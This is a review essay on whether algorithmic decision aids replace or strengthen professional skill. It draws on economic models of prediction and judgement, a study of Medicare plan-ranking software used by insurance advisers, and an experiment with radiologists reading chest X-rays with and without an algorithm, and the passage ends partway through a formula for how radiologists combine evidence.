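# Algorithmic Decision Aids and Professional Expertise: Substitutes or Complements?

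## What it means for a decision aid to replace or supplement expertise

A decision aid is software that gives a professional a prediction, score or recommendation about a case they are deciding. A radiologist may see the estimated chance that a scan shows a tumour. A judge may receive a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, and an insurance adviser may receive a ranked list of plans. Some aids are short statistical formulas, and others are large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The professional usually makes the final decision and can override the aid's recommendation.

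Economists disagree about whether decision aids replace professional skill or make it more valuable, partly because the evidence differs between occupations. Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues (2025), in *Equalizer or amplifier?*, treat it as an open question whether AI will narrow or widen differences in cognitive ability. Early research on generative AI found larger productivity gains for less-skilled workers, while the earlier spread of computers seems to have increased inequality across levels of education and reduced it across levels of cognitive ability. Some of the disagreement is only about words, because "substitute" and "complement" have at least three meanings in this literature, and the same aid can be a substitute in one sense and a complement in another.

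### The parts of a decision

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, base their economic analysis on the observation that different people or machines can supply different parts of a decision. These parts are information gathering, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means using the information to fill in an unknown fact, such as whether a liver mass is malignant. Judgement means working out how much each possible outcome matters, such as how bad it would be to operate on a healthy patient or send a sick one home.

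The economists' sense of judgement is narrower than the everyday one. People who praise a doctor's clinical judgement often mean that the doctor is good at guessing what is wrong, which the economists call prediction. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) illustrates the difference with a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. If the bank knew the payment was fraudulent, it would refuse it. If it is unsure, it needs to know the probability of fraud and how much it would lose by turning away an honest customer or by paying a thief. Software can supply the probability, but someone still has to weigh the two losses.

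On this account, an aid threatens experts who earn their living from prediction. London taxi drivers used to study for two to four years to learn the city's addresses and the shortest routes between them. Route-finding apps then gave much the same knowledge to anyone with a phone, and the drivers lost much of their advantage even though they knew the streets as well as ever. Agrawal and colleagues contrast the drivers with a brain surgeon who uses a pen-like probe during an operation to predict whether tissue contains cancer cells. The probe helps the surgeon, whose main skill is not prediction, remove more of the tumour and less healthy tissue.

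### Why cheaper prediction can raise or lower the value of judgement

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* formally models the interaction between prediction and judgement. A decision-maker chooses between a safe action with a known payoff S and a risky action that pays either R or r, where R > S > r. The world can be in one of two states, and in each state the risky action pays R with probability v. Prediction reveals the state. Only judgement, meaning effortful thought about a state, reveals which payoff applies there. Without either, the safe action is at least as good on average, since vR + (1 − v)r ≤ S.

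In an invented example, a surgeon can leave a patient alone, which is worth 60, or operate, which is worth either 100 or 0. The patient has one of two equally likely types of tumour, and for each type there is an even chance that operating is worth 100 for this patient. Prediction alone, which identifies the type, doesn't help, because operating is still worth only 50 on average. Judgement alone, which means working out what operating is worth for each type, would raise the expected payoff from 60 to 70 if it took no effort, because one time in four the surgeon would find that operating is right for both types and could go ahead without knowing which one the patient had. With both prediction and judgement the expected payoff is 80, so judgement adds 10 without prediction and 20 with it.

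Thinking takes time, though, and in the model delay reduces the payoff. The same numbers give three ranges. If the delay from working out the payoff for one type of tumour removes more than a quarter of the value at stake, even a surgeon with a perfect prediction will not do it, so the prediction is worth nothing. If the loss is between a quarter and about 6 per cent, prediction and judgement are complements, and a surgeon who thinks faster gets more out of the prediction. Below about 6 per cent, they are substitutes. Without a prediction, a surgeon this fast would go on to think about the second type whenever the first looked worth operating on, so thinking even faster would save time on both. With a prediction, the surgeon has only one type to think about, so the extra speed helps less.

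Whether prediction replaces or supplements judgement also depends on the kind of judgement. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) models judgement as the ability to notice hidden features of a risky action, either opportunities that make it better than it looks or costs that make it worse. Without a prediction, the cautious choice is the safe action, and only discovering an opportunity can change it. Given a reliable prediction that conditions are good, the decision-maker leans towards the risky action, and only discovering a hidden cost can change that choice. Better prediction therefore makes spotting opportunities less valuable and spotting hidden costs more valuable. For example, a loan officer who has a good credit score to work from is useful mainly for catching the applicant whose papers look fine but whose business is failing. For someone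 equally good at spotting both, prediction and judgement are complements only if the risky action could lose more than twice what it could gain, relative to the safe one.

All of this assumes that a person remains involved in the decision. If someone can specify in advance what to do in every predictable situation, better prediction allows a machine to make the whole decision. Agrawal and colleagues speculate that machines would then handle common cases, because people already know the right action, and cases that nobody can predict, because a fixed default does as well as anything else. People would decide the cases in between. This is a form of selective automation, in which software decides some cases alone and sends the rest to a human.

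The division of work between an aid and an expert can change. When an expert overrides an aid because of a hidden drawback, later software can learn from the override to anticipate such drawbacks. Agrawal and colleagues recognised this in 2018 and listed some obstacles: rare events leave too few examples, privacy restricts access to data, and experts have reason to sabotage the training of their own replacement. In their models from those years, they also assumed that no machine could work out what people value, which has held up poorly. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), the same economists, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, credit generative AI with aspects of judgement. They now distinguish opportunity judgement, which is seeing that something could be improved, from payoff judgement, which is knowing what to do in a given state. In this newer model, software substitutes for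 a worker's skill in carrying out the task, so a new tool may at first narrow the differences between workers. As the tool improves, differences in judgement matter more, and workers may diverge again.

### Three questions behind one pair of words

Economists usually call two inputs complements if more of one raises the value of having more of the other, and substitutes if it lowers that value. This definition is ambiguous for experts and decision aids, since "more" of an expert could mean greater skill or longer hours. Computer scientists use "complementarity" to mean that a human and a machine do better together than either does alone.

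A hypothetical example shows how these meanings differ. Working alone, a weak expert decides 60 per cent of cases correctly and a strong expert 80 per cent. With the aid, the weak expert decides 80 per cent correctly and the strong expert 85 per cent. The aid alone would decide 82 per cent correctly.

| | Alone | With the aid | Gain | Compared with the aid alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak expert | 60 | 80 | +20 | −2 |
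| Strong expert | 80 | 85 | +5 | +3 |

Whether an aid is a substitute for skill or a complement to it depends on the more skilled expert's gain minus the less skilled expert's gain. Here the difference is 5 − 20 = −15, which shrinks the gap between the two experts from 20 points to 5, so the aid is a substitute. A positive difference would have widened the gap and made the aid a complement.

Diminishing returns are one reason to expect a negative answer. In the 2025 model, a physician's diagnostic accuracy rises with skill multiplied by effort, steeply at first and then more slowly, and the aid adds a fixed amount to that product. At a given level of effort, the aid therefore improves accuracy more for a less skilled physician. But an accurate diagnosis is useful only if the physician knows how to act on it, and Agrawal and colleagues find that the aid's benefit also depends on that ability.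 An aid could therefore narrow the gap between physicians in diagnostic accuracy while widening the gap in how well their patients fare.

The result of the test also depends on how improvement is measured. Suppose another aid raised a weak expert's accuracy from 60 to 70 percent and a strong expert's from 90 to 95 percent. The weak expert gains more percentage points, but the strong expert eliminates half of their errors, compared with a quarter for the weak expert. Strong experts near the top of the scale have little room to improve, which may explain some of the narrowing that researchers report in the gap between weak and strong experts.

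A separate question is whether the expert and the aid together outperform each of them alone. The strong expert scores 80 alone and 85 with the aid, which scores 82 alone, so the team gain is 3 points. The weak expert improves a great deal with the aid but reaches only 80, below the aid's own 82, so there is no team gain. An employer who cared only about accuracy would let the aid decide the weak expert's cases alone. If a new version of the aid scored 90 alone and the experts' results stayed the same, it would substitute for skill to the same degree, but there would be no team gain with either expert.

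Neither result shows whether the employer needs fewer experts. If the aid cuts the time per decision by 20 per cent, a hundred decisions that used to take 100 hours now take 80. The aid is then a substitute for expert labour, meaning that it lowers the demand for experts' working time, unless the number of decisions rises by at least 25 per cent, since 125 decisions would again take 100 hours. Agrawal and colleagues point out that if the number of scans is fixed, faster reading means less work for radiologists, but that faster, cheaper and more accurate reading could also lead to many more scans.

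Decision aids can affect pay as well as hours. A weak expert with the aid now does as well as a strong expert did without it, so an employer content with 80 per cent no longer has to pay for the strong one. The effect on pay depends on which tasks the software removes. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Expertise* that automating an occupation's expert tasks has the opposite effect on wages and employment from automating its inexpert tasks.

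Authors do not always say which of the three questions they are answering. *Managing Intelligence* (Gruber, Handel and colleagues, 2020), a study of Medicare insurance advisers, describes the same tool as both a complement to skill on average and a substitute across the skill distribution.

### What the expert knows and the software does not

The strong expert can improve on the aid even though the expert is less accurate. The usual explanation is that the expert has contextual information, meaning facts about a case that are not available to the aid. For example, a physician may notice that a patient looks exhausted, or hear about a symptom that nobody has entered in the record.

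*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a piece of information as the largest reduction in expected loss that anyone could achieve by using it. If v(H) is the value of what the human knows, and v(H, A) is the value of that knowledge together with the aid's output, then the aid's marginal value to this human is v(H, A) − v(H). This difference is never negative, because a decision-maker who reasons correctly can ignore the aid. Under this Bayesian benchmark, a correct reasoner never does worse on average with more information, though they may do worse in a particular case.

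The marginal value of an aid can differ greatly from its value when used alone. For example, a disease might affect 1 patient in 100 and warrant treatment only if its probability exceeds one half. The doctor observes a sign that is ten times as common in the sick as in the healthy, which raises the probability to about 9 per cent. The aid flags the patient because of a laboratory pattern that is also ten times as common in the sick. Neither finding alone justifies treatment. If the two are independent, together they raise the probability to just over 50 per cent, and the doctor should treat.

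Suppose the aid's flag rests on the same sign the doctor has already noticed. The flag adds no information, so the probability that the patient is ill is still 9 per cent. A doctor who counts the evidence twice will estimate 50 per cent and treat a patient who is probably healthy. Amin and colleagues therefore express the actual benefit of an aid as its marginal value minus a penalty for the way the human uses it. When the penalty is larger than the marginal value, the aid makes decisions worse, even though its output is informative.

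Anyone who sees the aid's recommendation can score 82 by copying it every time. The weak expert in the table scores 80, so they lose at least 2 points by overriding the aid in the wrong cases. The loss could be much larger, since an expert with useful contextual information should score above 82.

### Measuring accuracy and skill in real decisions

Figures such as 60 and 80 per cent can be calculated only if somebody can find out afterwards which decisions were right, and often nobody can. A court, for example, learns whether a defendant would have returned for trial only if the judge released that defendant. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Past decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample of all cases. Adjusting for the facts on file does not solve the problem,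 because the decision-makers may have acted on things they never recorded. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) address this situation in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering the problem as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. When the company's loan officers approved an applicant whom the model would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right. When the officers refused an applicant whom the model would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record. If this second group makes up 10 per cent of all applicants, then for every hundred applicants overall, the model makes 10 more mistakes than the officers on this group if all of its members would have defaulted, and 10 fewer if all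 would have repaid. The difference between the model's and the officers' overall error rates is therefore uncertain across a range of 20 percentage points, which is wider than most of the effects that researchers hope to find.

A randomised trial removes part of the uncertainty. In a method that Ben-Michael and colleagues published in 2025 and D'Amour explains, researchers randomly choose whether a human decides each case with or without the aid. Both groups then contain about the same share of applicants who would repay. Nobody knows that share, but it cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's. They must assume that a borrower's repayment depends on getting the loan and not on how the lender reached the decision. The trial can show whether officers decide better with the aid than without it. It gives only a range for how the aid alone compares with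 officers, though a narrower one than a comparison with either group by itself would give. A team gain is therefore harder to prove than an improvement over unaided officers, because it requires a comparison with the aid alone.

The skill gap is also hard to measure, because hospitals send hard cases to their best doctors, who may then end up with the worst records. If an organisation assigns cases at random, each expert faces the same mix on average, so lasting differences in results reflect the experts rather than their caseloads. Gruber and colleagues could compare insurance agents this way because the exchange they studied assigned customers to agents at random. Random assignment also helps with selective labels, because a lenient loan officer approves some applicants whom a strict colleague would have refused, which shows how such applicants turn out.

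An expert's score on a batch of cases depends partly on luck. One who is right 70 per cent of the time in the long run can easily score 64 or 76 per cent on a batch of 50. If researchers rank experts on one batch, some will be at the bottom because they were unlucky and some at the top because they were lucky. On the next batch, the bottom group's scores will rise and the top group's will fall even without an aid, which is the same pattern an aid would produce if it substituted for skill. To separate this effect from the aid's, researchers can rank the experts on one batch and take their "before" scores from another, or keep a comparison group that works without the aid.

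## Medicare advisers given software that ranks insurance plans

Medicare, the public health insurance that covers most Americans over 65, lets members choose coverage from a private insurer through a Medicare Advantage plan. About a third of members did so in 2019. The plans differ in their premiums, in how much of each medical bill the patient pays, and in which doctors and hospitals they cover. The cheapest plan for each person depends largely on their future illnesses, and people who choose alone often pay far more than they need to.

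Gruber and colleagues examined whether professional advisers do better, and whether software helps them. They studied a private exchange that sells these plans to retirees of several large employers. Retirees who use it must go through an adviser, and the exchange assigns advisers to appointments at random. Each customer chooses from about a dozen plans. The data cover 31,090 customers and 835 advisers in 2015, and 27,739 customers and 732 advisers in 2017; 2016 had too few customers to analyse. Advisers earned an hourly wage and a bonus for each enrolment, and the bonus was the same for every Medicare Advantage plan. Many American brokers earn commissions that vary by insurer, so these advisers had unusually little reason to push a bad plan.

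A company named Picwell supplied the ranking software. In 2015 it was a separate program that became available only a few weeks before the busy season, and few advisers used it regularly. Gruber and colleagues suggest that some did not know about it, while others could not explain its recommendations or did not trust them. By 2017 the exchange had built the software into its enrolment program, trained the advisers and required them to request a ranking for every customer, though they could still override it. The exchange made these changes together, so the study measures their combined effect rather than the effect of the ranking alone.

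### From a list of prescriptions to a score

The adviser enters the customer's age, sex, home county and regular prescriptions. A machine-learning model, trained on the insurance claims of about 1.2 million Medicare Advantage members, uses the age, sex and prescriptions to match the customer with a group of similar people. For each plan on offer, the software calculates how much each person in the group would have paid toward their own medical bills from the following year. The average of these payments is the customer's expected out-of-pocket cost under that plan. Adding a year's premiums gives the plan's expected total cost.

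Two plans with the same expected cost can carry different risks, so the software adds a penalty for uncertainty, equal to the extra premium a cautious person would pay to know the bill in advance. It calculates the penalty with a standard formula in which a parameter, γ, represents the degree of caution. The exchange's version set γ at 0.0004 for everybody because it could not ask customers about their attitudes to risk. At that value, the software treats a plan with an even chance of leaving the customer to pay nothing or $2,000 as costing about $1,195, the $1,000 average plus a $195 penalty. The best plan by this measure gets the highest score on a 100-point scale, and the others score lower the further they fall short of it. Scores of 90 or more appear in green, 75 to 89 in yellow and the rest in red.

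These predictions were rough. The model explained about 7 per cent of the variation in members' medical spending, excluding drugs. Medicare's own formula explained about 2 per cent for new members and 12.5 per cent for continuing members, whose past diagnoses it could use. In employer insurance, where the software had each person's earlier claims, the same technology explained 32 per cent of the variation in total spending. The 2017 predictions therefore seem to have been weak mostly because the software had so little data on each customer.

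### A dollar of premium and a dollar of medical bills

Gruber and colleagues needed a standard of good advice that did not depend on how ill each customer turned out to be. They reasoned that, apart from the difference in risk, a customer should be indifferent between paying an extra dollar in premiums and an extra dollar in expected out-of-pocket costs.

To see how advisers and customers actually weighed the two, they estimated a model in which every plan has a value:

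value = −a × premium − b × expected out-of-pocket cost + other features + chance

The other features include risk, the deductible (what a customer pays before the insurance starts paying), the breadth of the doctor network and the insurer's brand. The model assumes that the customer and adviser together pick the plan with the highest value, and the researchers look for the weights that best reproduce people's choices. If the advice is sound, a equals b. The deductible should carry almost no weight of its own, because the expected cost and the risk already include its effect on the customer's bills.

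In 2015 the choices failed this test badly. An extra $100 of annual premium lowered the odds of a customer choosing a plan by about 9 per cent, while an extra $100 of expected medical bills lowered them by only 1.5 per cent. The ratio of the weight on premiums to the weight on expected bills was 6.5. Customers and advisers also avoided high deductibles far more than the money at stake could justify and, other things equal, favoured riskier plans. In 2017 an extra $100 of premium lowered the odds by 6 per cent and an extra $100 of expected bills lowered them by 7 per cent, so the ratio was close to 1. The weight on the deductible fell by almost nine-tenths, and customers and advisers now favoured less risky plans.

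Bad guesses about medical bills do not by themselves explain the 2015 advisers' ratio of 6.5. Gruber and colleagues simulated advisers who treated all dollars alike but misjudged the bills by random amounts, and the ratio stayed below 2 even when errors were typically as large as $3,000. The real advisers seem to have shared their customers' habit of looking first at the premium.

In 2015 the average customer chose a plan expected to cost $1,261 a year more in total than the cheapest plan available, a loss equal to about 30 per cent of the total cost. The average loss fell to $895 in 2017, and the share of customers who chose a plan within $500 of the cheapest rose from 24 to 47 per cent.

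### Whether the software caused the improvement

The exchange introduced the software for all advisers at once, so there was no randomly assigned comparison group. The estimate comes from comparing 2017 with 2015, and anything else that changed between those years could have contributed to the difference.

The plans on offer also changed between 2015 and 2017. To account for this, Gruber and colleagues simulated which 2017 plans customers would have bought if they and their advisers had weighed features as they did in 2015. The average loss in the simulation was $1,173, $278 more than the actual loss in 2017. This difference is their main estimate of what the software was worth to a customer each year.

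Tastes might also have changed across the country. To check, Gruber and colleagues examined Medicare Advantage enrolment in the counties the exchange served and in similar counties, covering about 16 million people in 2015. Choices on the exchange moved sharply towards plans that pay a larger share of members' bills, but choices nationally did not. A national trend is therefore an unlikely explanation, although something else specific to the exchange could have changed. Its staff did change, and only 305 advisers worked there in both years. Average experience fell from four years to three, which should have made the advice worse, if anything, and the choice model gave similar results for the 305 alone.

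All four economists own stakes in Picwell, which also supplied the data. Samuel Kina worked for the company, and Jonathan Kolstad co-founded it and was its chief data scientist, according to ExpertFile, a directory of experts. The economists disclose their stakes in the paper and describe the findings as their own views. Disclosure does not change the fact that the measure of success also comes from Picwell. The loss on each choice is the software's estimate of what the customer gave up, so an adviser who picks plans from the top of the software's list reduces the measured loss whether or not the estimates are right. For example, if a customer mentions a knee operation planned for the spring, a plan with a high premium and low hospital charges may be the best choice, but the study would count it as a mistake.

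Gruber and colleagues also looked at whether customers changed plans a year later, an outcome the software does not calculate. Among those who had bought their top-scoring plan in 2017, 3.2 per cent switched, compared with 6.8 per cent of those with yellow plans and 8.4 per cent of those with red ones. People who turn down a recommendation may be more inclined to switch anyway, so the researchers also compared customers by adviser. Customers were assigned to advisers at random, and those whose advisers followed the ranking more closely switched less. These advisers do not seem to have been better to begin with, because their customers' losses in 2015 had been no smaller than other customers'.

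The reported size of this effect is hard to believe. Gruber and colleagues report that customers were 7 percentage points less likely to switch if their adviser's plans scored 3 points higher on average. Yet even among customers with red plans, only 8.4 per cent switched. The regression table suggests that the 7-point figure comes from misreading a probit or logit coefficient as a change in percentage points. The table gives one insurer a coefficient of 0.84, which is ordinary in those models but makes no sense as a change in probability. If so, the effect is less than one percentage point. The result still suggests that customers were slightly happier with higher-scoring plans.

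### Weak and strong advisers

Gruber and colleagues ranked the advisers by their customers' average loss in 2015, adjusted for the customers' age, sex and predicted costs. Customers of the worst fifth of advisers lost almost twice as much as customers of the best fifth. The researchers then used the same simulation that produced the $278 to estimate each group's gain in 2017.

| Advisers by 2015 results | Average loss per customer, 2015 | Gain per customer, 2017 | Average call, 2015 | Average call, 2017 |
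|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fifth | $893 | −$55 | 54 min | 39 min |
| Second fifth | $1,086 | $118 | 53 min | 44 min |
| Third fifth | $1,213 | $133 | 49 min | 43 min |
| Fourth fifth | $1,369 | $305 | 54 min | 42 min |
| Worst fifth | $1,734 | $354 | 57 min | 43 min |

The best advisers gained $409 less than the worst advisers, so by this measure the software was a substitute for skill. In the choice model for 2015, the worst advisers' customers gave premiums about 16 times the weight of expected medical bills, and the best advisers' customers gave them about twice the weight. In 2017 the ratio was near 1 in every group. Better advisers had not been more experienced, and their calls had not been noticeably longer, but they had looked beyond the premium. The software showed expected medical bills to every adviser.

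Luck may account for part of the narrowing. Advisers had an average of 37 customers each in 2015, and even within the middle fifth of advisers, the standard deviation of customers' losses was $1,000. Chance would therefore typically move an adviser's average by about $165 in either direction ($1,000 divided by the square root of 37). If all advisers had been equally skilled, luck would still have produced a gap of about $220 between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The actual gap was $350, so some of the "worst" advisers had probably just had a bad year.

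Gruber and colleagues give two reasons for discounting this. The weights converge in the same way among advisers with more than 50 customers in each year, whose averages depend less on luck. They also argue that luck should have pulled the best advisers down as much as it lifted the worst, whereas the best hardly changed. But this second argument doesn't hold if the software helped everyone. Suppose it saved every customer $170, about the average of the five gains in the table. Suppose also that, as luck evened out, the best advisers' customers lost $200 and the worst advisers' customers gained $200. The best group would then show a loss of $30 and the worst a gain of $370, much as in the table.

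Gruber and colleagues do not report a test that ranks advisers using one group of customers and measures their baseline using another. They acknowledge that some narrowing was almost inevitable once all the advisers worked from the same list. It is unclear how much of the $409 came from the software.

The software shortened the best advisers' calls by 15 minutes with hardly any loss of quality. The average call fell from 59 to 48 minutes across all appointments, and from 53 to 42 minutes according to the separate averages for each adviser group. Both are savings of about a fifth. The software therefore also substitutes for expert labour, unless shorter calls bring in more customers. The number of customers depends mainly on how many retirees the client employers send. The exchange had not yet used the saved time to reduce its number of advisers, and each handled about 37 Medicare Advantage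 customers in 2017, the same as in 2015.

### Doctor networks and Kaiser Permanente

The score accounted for cost and risk but not for which doctors a plan covered, so advisers who relied on the ranking might have stopped asking about doctors. Gruber and colleagues found no sign of this. Network breadth carried at least as much weight in plan choices in 2017 as in 2015, for both weak and strong advisers. However, they measured breadth as the share of requested doctors that each plan covered in a given state, so their results cannot show whether advisers found the plan that included a particular customer's cardiologist.

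In 2015 customers strongly preferred Blue Cross Blue Shield, United and Humana to little-known regional insurers that sold similar plans. By 2017 the preference for Blue Cross had almost vanished, and customers slightly favoured the regional insurers over United and Humana. The preference for Kaiser Permanente shrank by about a third but remained far larger than for any other brand. Kaiser runs its own hospitals and employs its own doctors, so customers may have good reason to pay extra for it.

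The customers who gave up Kaiser were mainly those for whom it was most expensive. Among people who stood to lose more than $1,000 a year by choosing Kaiser, 61 per cent chose it in 2015 and 25 per cent in 2017. Many others still chose it at an expected cost of around $500. A sensible adviser would combine the two kinds of information this way, overriding the ranking when the customer cares about Kaiser's doctors and the extra cost is moderate. Later switching fits this account. With the plan's score held constant, Kaiser customers were less likely than customers of regional insurers to leave the following year, while customers of the other big brands were more likely to.

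These results explain the statement that the software is "a complement to skill on average" and a substitute across the skill distribution. On average, advisers with the software did better than advisers without it and still contributed knowledge that it lacked. Across the skill distribution, weaker advisers gained more. Only the second finding concerns complements and substitutes for skill in the sense defined earlier. Neither establishes a team gain, because nobody tested the software without an adviser. Judged by expected cost, the software alone would have won such a test, because by its own estimates a customer who always took the top-ranked plan would lose almost nothing, while customers with advisers lost $895. Any team gain must come from what the score leaves out, such as Kaiser's doctors, and the study puts no dollar value on that.

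In the abstract of the original version, from April 2020, Gruber and colleagues reported that weaker advisers with the software gave better recommendations than the best advisers had given without it. The averages suggest something closer to a tie, since the average loss was $895 for all customers in 2017 and $893 for the best advisers' customers in 2015. The April 2021 revision keeps the main estimates and repeats the claim in the body of the paper, but omits it from the abstract, which ends with a warning about the insurance market. The paper had not appeared in a journal by December 2025, when the EconPapers index listed it only as a working paper.

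The warning concerns adverse selection, in which sick customers gather in generous plans while healthy ones avoid them. Those plans then cost more to run, so their premiums rise and more healthy customers leave. In 2015 a customer's health was barely related to the premium of the plan they chose. In 2017 sicker customers tended to pick plans with higher premiums, and the healthiest tenth had moved away from such plans. Gruber and colleagues do not estimate the harm. On this exchange it was probably small, because Medicare pays insurers more for sicker members and the exchange supplied only a tiny share of the insurers' customers. If such software became common, they add, insurers might design plans to score well and spend less on whatever the score omits.

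### The same kind of advice without an adviser

Customers can also use this kind of software themselves. Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019), in *How do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, tested this with older Californians choosing Medicare drug insurance for 2017. They randomly divided 1,185 volunteers into three groups. One group could log in to see what each plan would cost them, given their own prescriptions, and Medicare's star rating of the plan's quality. Another could see the same information, plus an overall score for each plan and a "recommended for you" label on the best three. The control group got a reminder of the deadline and links to public sources of help.

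In the control group, 28 per cent changed plans. Access to the version with scores raised this figure by 8 percentage points, or by 10 points among people who logged in. The expected savings from their new choices were about 80 per cent larger than in the control group. Access to the version without scores raised switching by only 1 point, which could easily be chance. The score only combined the cost and star rating that both versions showed.

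The score seems to have worked partly by changing what people cared about. *How Do Consumers Interact with Digital Expert Advice?* (Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale, 2024), the final version of the study, estimates that people who saw scores were willing to pay 14 per cent less for the most popular brand, and 37 per cent less for an extra star, than people who saw only the information. Brands lost much of their appeal on the retirees' exchange too. Whether this is an improvement depends on what a brand is worth. Bundorf and colleagues note that some economists think apparent mistakes in choosing insurance partly reflect things researchers cannot easily observe, such as good customer service. The same objection applies to the $1,261 loss on the exchange, since some of that money may have bought things customers valued.

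The two settings differ most in whom the software reached. Bundorf and colleagues invited 29,451 patients of a Californian medical group, and 4 per cent enrolled. They used the trial's results to model how strongly different kinds of people respond to the advice, then applied the model to everyone they had invited. The people with the largest predicted responses were the least likely to sign up. They tended to be older, were more often women or members of ethnic minorities, and seldom used their online medical records. The model predicts that the software would have raised the switching rate among those who did not enrol by 3 to 4 percentage points more than it did among the volunteers. This prediction is tentative because the trial was too small to rule out that everyone responds equally.

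The control group provides firmer evidence that voluntary software attracts people who need it less because they are already shopping around. Its members learned only when they logged in that they would get no software. Those who logged in were 21 percentage points more likely to change plans than those who did not, although the reminder they saw may explain some of the difference. The group with scores was also 8 points more likely than the control group to spend over an hour on the decision, whereas on the exchange the software shortened the calls.

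In *Can machine-based advice help you make better financial decisions?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Kate Bundorf and Maria Polyakova suggest sending people personal recommendations in ways that do not require them to go online. A telephone adviser with the software is one such way. From 2017 every retiree who bought a plan through the exchange got the benefit of the ranking, including those who would never have logged in to look for it, but only because the exchange required its advisers to run the software. Most advisers had neglected it while it was optional.

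## Radiologists reading chest X-rays and mammograms

Radiology allows a fuller comparison than the Medicare study did, since the same image can go to a radiologist, to an algorithm, or to a radiologist who sees the algorithm's output. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues compared all three on chest X-rays in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They first circulated the paper in 2023 and revised it in August 2026. Nikhil Agarwal, an economist at MIT, is not the Ajay Agrawal who models prediction and judgement.

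### Four ways of reading an X-ray

The experiment involved 227 radiologists. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and 33 worked for a Vietnamese hospital group. The radiologists read X-rays of 324 past patients of Stanford's health system. For each patient, they estimated the probability of various conditions and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main results concern airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, and cardiomediastinal abnormality, an unusual appearance of the heart or the centre of the chest.

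Agarwal and colleagues varied whether radiologists saw the algorithm's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which gave four conditions. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The algorithm used only the image, so the history was contextual information that it did not have. This information can help a radiologist interpret the image. For example, a cloudy area could be pus from pneumonia or blood, and cancer becomes more likely if the patient has no cough.

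The algorithm was CheXpert, which university researchers trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and published in 2019. Before starting, the participants read about its accuracy, looked at 50 examples of its output and answered questions to show they understood it.

The researchers used three designs because each has a weakness. In the largest, 159 radiologists each read X-rays from 60 patients, 15 under each condition. Nobody saw a patient twice, so memory could not distort the results, but the researchers could not observe how the algorithm changed a radiologist's mind about a particular patient. The Vietnamese radiologists read the same 60 patients' X-rays under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between sessions to help them forget the cases. The other 35 radiologists read 50 patients' X-rays without the algorithm and then again with it. This order kept the algorithm's predictions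 from influencing the first reading, but a second look might have helped the radiologists even without the algorithm. The three designs gave similar results.

To decide who was right, Agarwal and colleagues asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital, to read the X-rays of all 324 patients along with their histories. A condition counted as present if the specialists' average estimate of its probability was above 50 per cent, so "accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with the specialists. Medical records would not have been enough to show who was right, because many chest conditions have no definitive test. Where tests do exist, the selective labels problem arises again, because doctors mostly order them for patients who already look ill.

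### A more accurate algorithm and no better decisions

Agarwal and colleagues compared the algorithm with the radiologists using the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the algorithm or radiologist gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has a condition than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The measure depends only on the order of the scores, so a radiologist who overstates every probability can still have a high AUC.

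The algorithm's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78 per cent of the participants. A statistical formula that combined a radiologist's reading with the algorithm's prediction reached 0.88, higher than 86 per cent of them. The radiologists' readings therefore contained information that the algorithm's predictions lacked, and someone who combined the two well would have done better than either alone.

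The radiologists paid attention to the algorithm's predictions but came no closer to the specialists' verdicts. Without the predictions, their probabilities differed from the algorithm's by an average of 21 percentage points, and seeing the predictions reduced this gap by about 18 per cent. Their average error, the distance between their probability and the specialists' verdict of 0 or 100 per cent, was about 23 points with the X-ray alone. Seeing the predictions raised it by 0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.4, so the true effect is probably within about a point of zero. The predictions also made the radiologists about 4 per cent slower. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. Clinical history reduced the average error by 0.9 points, or 4 per cent.

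Gains in some cases and losses in others cancel out in the average. Seeing the algorithm's prediction made radiologists more accurate when it put the probability of a condition below 20 per cent, but less accurate when the prediction was in the middle of the range. Too few patients had predictions above 80 per cent to tell whether seeing them helped.

The algorithm's effect also depended on the radiologist's own opinion, helping those who had been unsure and harming those who had been confident that the patient did not have the condition. Some of this harm would appear on any second reading, because a radiologist who has given a healthy patient a 2 per cent probability of having the condition has little room to improve and could easily do worse. The split by the algorithm's prediction avoids this problem. It shows that the radiologists used the information incorrectly, since correct reasoning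 would never make them do worse on average with a middling prediction than with none.

About 48 per cent of the radiologists in the experiment improved with the algorithm. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of the same data by Feiyang Yu and others, which found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would improve. The aid was therefore not clearly a substitute for skill or a complement to it, unlike the insurance software, which seemed to help weak advisers most. According to a 2026 paper by Daniel Martin that they also cite, radiologists with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more.

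### Two errors in combining evidence

To explain these results, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula for how a radiologist forms an opinion after seeing the algorithm's prediction. It uses odds, the probability that the patient has the condition divided by the probability that they do not:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the algorithm's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

The strength of the algorithm's evidence is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the patient had the condition than if they did not. A correct reasoner calculates this ratio given what they have already seen in the X-ray, and sets both b and d to 1.

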